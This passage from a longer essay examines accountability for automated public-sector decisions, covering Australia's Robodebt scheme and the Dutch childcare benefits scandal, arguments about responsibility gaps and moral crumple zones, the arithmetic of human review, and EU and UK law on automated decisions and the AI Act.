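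The agency demanded A$2,754 from Deanna Amato, a government worker. It sent eight letters to an old address, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, and she first heard of the debt when the agency took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, the agency recalculated the overpayment at A$1.48, as The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported.

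### Savings as the measure of success

The Royal Commission published its findings in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for exact pay records. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. People had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

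The law required income to be assessed by the fortnight because Parliament wanted to help people when they were short of money. But in its 2015 budget the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By that measure, a payment from someone who had lost her payslips counted as a success whether or not she owed the money.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document that ministers received in February 2015 said legislation would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

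The usual checks then failed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme met legal requirements, after officials had given his office a false account of the earlier advice. An appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove what anyone had earned. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, dealt with those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

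When another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. In Amato's case, a court finally declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

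The first Robodebt class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and most of the fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. She puts the number of people affected at about 450,000 and the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to include the cancelled debts. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

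### What happened to the officials

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. It named only two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice on the scheme in 2017. Renée Leon had committed 13, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman. The commission could not punish either because they had left, but for the next five years they must disclose the findings if asked when applying for public service work. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who still worked in the public service.

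The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent former judge reopened the matter. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

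It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* quotes Morrison as saying that he had followed his department's advice and that the advice was wrong. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings, because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

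Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account under the scheme, told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Her frustration is understandable, but anyone accused of wrongdoing should have the protection the officials got. The investigators had to establish what each official knew and did, whereas the scheme had treated a missing payslip as sufficient proof of a debt.

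### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

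The model selected some of the people to investigate, but the officials' own rules caused much of the harm. If parents could not account for part of their childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €9,000 and could not prove a €200 payment might have to repay all €9,000. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until 2019.

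A more accurate model would have done little to help a family that was missing one receipt. Some cases began without the model, when investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud and pursued whole groups of parents who used it.

Parents went into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine moved taxpayers' money from one public body to another. As in Australia, the state accepted a duty to compensate people, but nobody went to prison.

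### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think automation makes it impossible to blame anyone fairly. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee how it will behave. A system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. If so, nobody is responsible for any harm that results, even though people caused it by building and using the system.

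The argument does not fit Robodebt. Anyone who understood the rule could have predicted a demand like Priya's with simple arithmetic, and departmental lawyers had objected to the rule before the scheme began. Investigators had trouble assigning blame because many people had contributed to the scheme, key officials had left and some had concealed what they knew. Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors the problem of many hands, which existed long before computers.

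Language models support Matthias's argument better. Suppose a model's summary of an asylum case leaves out an arrest, and the caseworker refuses the claim as a result. The engineers who trained the model knew nothing about the applicant, and the officials who wrote the prompt may have asked for every important event. None of them could reasonably have been expected to foresee that particular omission.

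They could still have foreseen that some summaries would be faulty. In the Home Office's own checks, 15 per cent of a sample failed even after a second review. A department that knows this and distributes unchecked summaries is responsible for accepting that risk, just as a bus company that skips brake inspections is responsible for a crash it could not have predicted in detail. The gap therefore seems to affect blame for individual errors more than responsibility for using the system.

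Public bodies can make that responsibility easier to trace by recording who chose the objective, who set the threshold and who decided how much time staff would have for checking. They can also insist on the right to test a product before buying it. A small council may lack the expertise to test products well, and a supplier may refuse to disclose how its product works. In that case the council should answer for buying something it could not test, and the supplier for any claims it made about accuracy.

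### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about blame falling on the wrong person than about nobody being blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Many of her examples come from aviation and nuclear power, where official accounts of accidents stressed operators' mistakes even though the machines had given them confusing information or little real control.

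Ministers say asylum caseworkers must read all the evidence, but the Home Office also counts the 23 minutes per case saved by transcript summaries as a benefit. A caseworker who reads every transcript in full may miss her productivity target. If she reads only the summary, she breaks the rule and may miss something. If a wrong refusal comes to light, the Home Office could blame her, although it chose the tool, the rule and the target.

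She would bear some blame if she had ignored the transcript when she had time to read it. But an investigator would need to ask whether the Home Office gave staff enough time to follow its instructions. The Australian Public Service Commission found that front-line and junior staff had raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened.

Robodebt also pushed work and blame onto people outside the government. The government expected recipients to find mistakes in its calculations, even though the debt notices did not explain those calculations. Recipients who failed could face a penalty and debt collectors.

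### Does human review work?

Many safeguards rely on an official who can overrule the computer. Suppose the computer gives the wrong answer in 100 of 1,000 cases. The official corrects half of those errors but also overrules 5 per cent of the 900 right answers. She removes 50 errors and adds 45, so the total falls only from 100 to 95.

More generally, let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of right answers she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

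*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

To reduce the number of errors, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A reviewer who improves the results of a poor tool can therefore worsen those of a good one, unless some errors matter much more than others.

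Experiments on how people use such advice have had mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three studies with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than the others, so the study found no sign of automation bias.

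The second study repeated this test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An agency could install an unbiased algorithm and still get biased decisions if its staff accepted warnings about negatively stereotyped groups more readily.

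The third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, and people may take more care in a survey than when they are busy at work. One positive and one negative result are not enough to show how common selective adherence is among officials.

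*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports a related tendency among Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers might catch a bad recommendation, but they might also reject a sound one that challenged a prejudice.

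Evidence from real workplaces is somewhat more encouraging. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined a tool's advice with their own judgement. Some avoided the tool, but few simply deferred to it. Officials may not notice or admit their deference, so interviews could understate it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova avoided that problem in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by studying a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they had not been told about the fault.

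The hotline staff had other information to compare with the score. An official who relies on a summary may have only the information the model selected. Most experiments on oversight have tested scores or recommendations, but research on summaries suggests reasons for concern. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to draw overly broad conclusions. The study covered science summaries and models that companies have since replaced, so it does not provide an error rate for drug review or asylum.

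In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that governments should have to show that human oversight works in a particular setting before they use it to justify an algorithm. This would be a fairer test than asking whether a human was present, though people would still have to agree on which decisions are mistakes.

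### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A public body or company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

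A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA would have no legal duty to.

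In February 2025, in a second credit-scoring case, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. A complicated formula is not enough. Telling people how the result would have changed if their personal data had been different may help.

The SCHUFA ruling could matter for a welfare office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. Its implications for language models are less clear. An interview summary written by a language model may influence a caseworker as strongly as a score, but it doesn't state a probability or recommend an outcome. A court would have to decide whether preparing the summary can amount to making the decision.

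### The EU AI Act and the UK's new rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes many public-sector systems as "high-risk", including those that help decide who receives essential benefits and, in most cases, those that help officials examine asylum applications. Developers of such a system have to manage its risks, test it, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use it have to assign trained staff with the authority to intervene, and usually have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

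Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. The Act's bans on a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

The Act has two gaps that bear on the cases here. It is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. It also exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk and perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals. The developer of a summary tool could argue that summarising is preparatory. Whether that argument should succeed depends on whether officials still read the evidence, which the developer may not know.

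The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in many more circumstances, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions.

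These rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Asylum claims contain a lot of sensitive data, but a caseworker who reads a summary and writes the refusal herself probably counts as meaningfully involved. If so, the applicant's main protection would come from other law. One example is the duty to consider relevant evidence, a duty that the barristers advising the Open Rights Group relied on.

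### Can a court review the weights?

All these laws work best when a public body has broken a rule or failed to explain itself. The Australian court could declare Amato's debt unlawful because the legislation required evidence of her income in each fortnight. If Parliament had first changed the law to permit averaging, she would have had a much weaker case, although the calculation would have been just as unfair to people with irregular earnings.

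The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but accuracy depends on what it is measured against. Amsterdam could have reported how often Smart Check agreed with past investigators, or how evenly it spread needless investigations across groups. Both figures might be correct but satisfy different people. Human review doesn't settle which measure to use either, since a caseworker who reconsiders an application will normally apply her employer's success criterion.

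Courts sometimes look at the balance between aims, as the Dutch court did when it ruled against the SyRI welfare fraud system. Discrimination law can also rule out certain weights, as OPTN feared when it considered matching kidneys by age. But judges usually set outer limits and let elected politicians or agencies choose within them, partly because judges are no better placed than anyone else to know the right balance.

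An auditor could examine more than a court normally does. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use, and that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. Such a body could calculate what would happen under other weights and ask an agency to defend its choice in public. It could test the kidney formula this way. For an FDA review, it would first need to find out whether the reviewer had used Elsa, because the published approval documents do not appear to include this information.

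Even a strong auditor would need a view on who may change the weights. A court might rule that OPTN should have consulted patients before raising the weight on distance for lungs from 10 to 15 per cent, but it would be very unlikely to rule that the right figure was 12 per cent.
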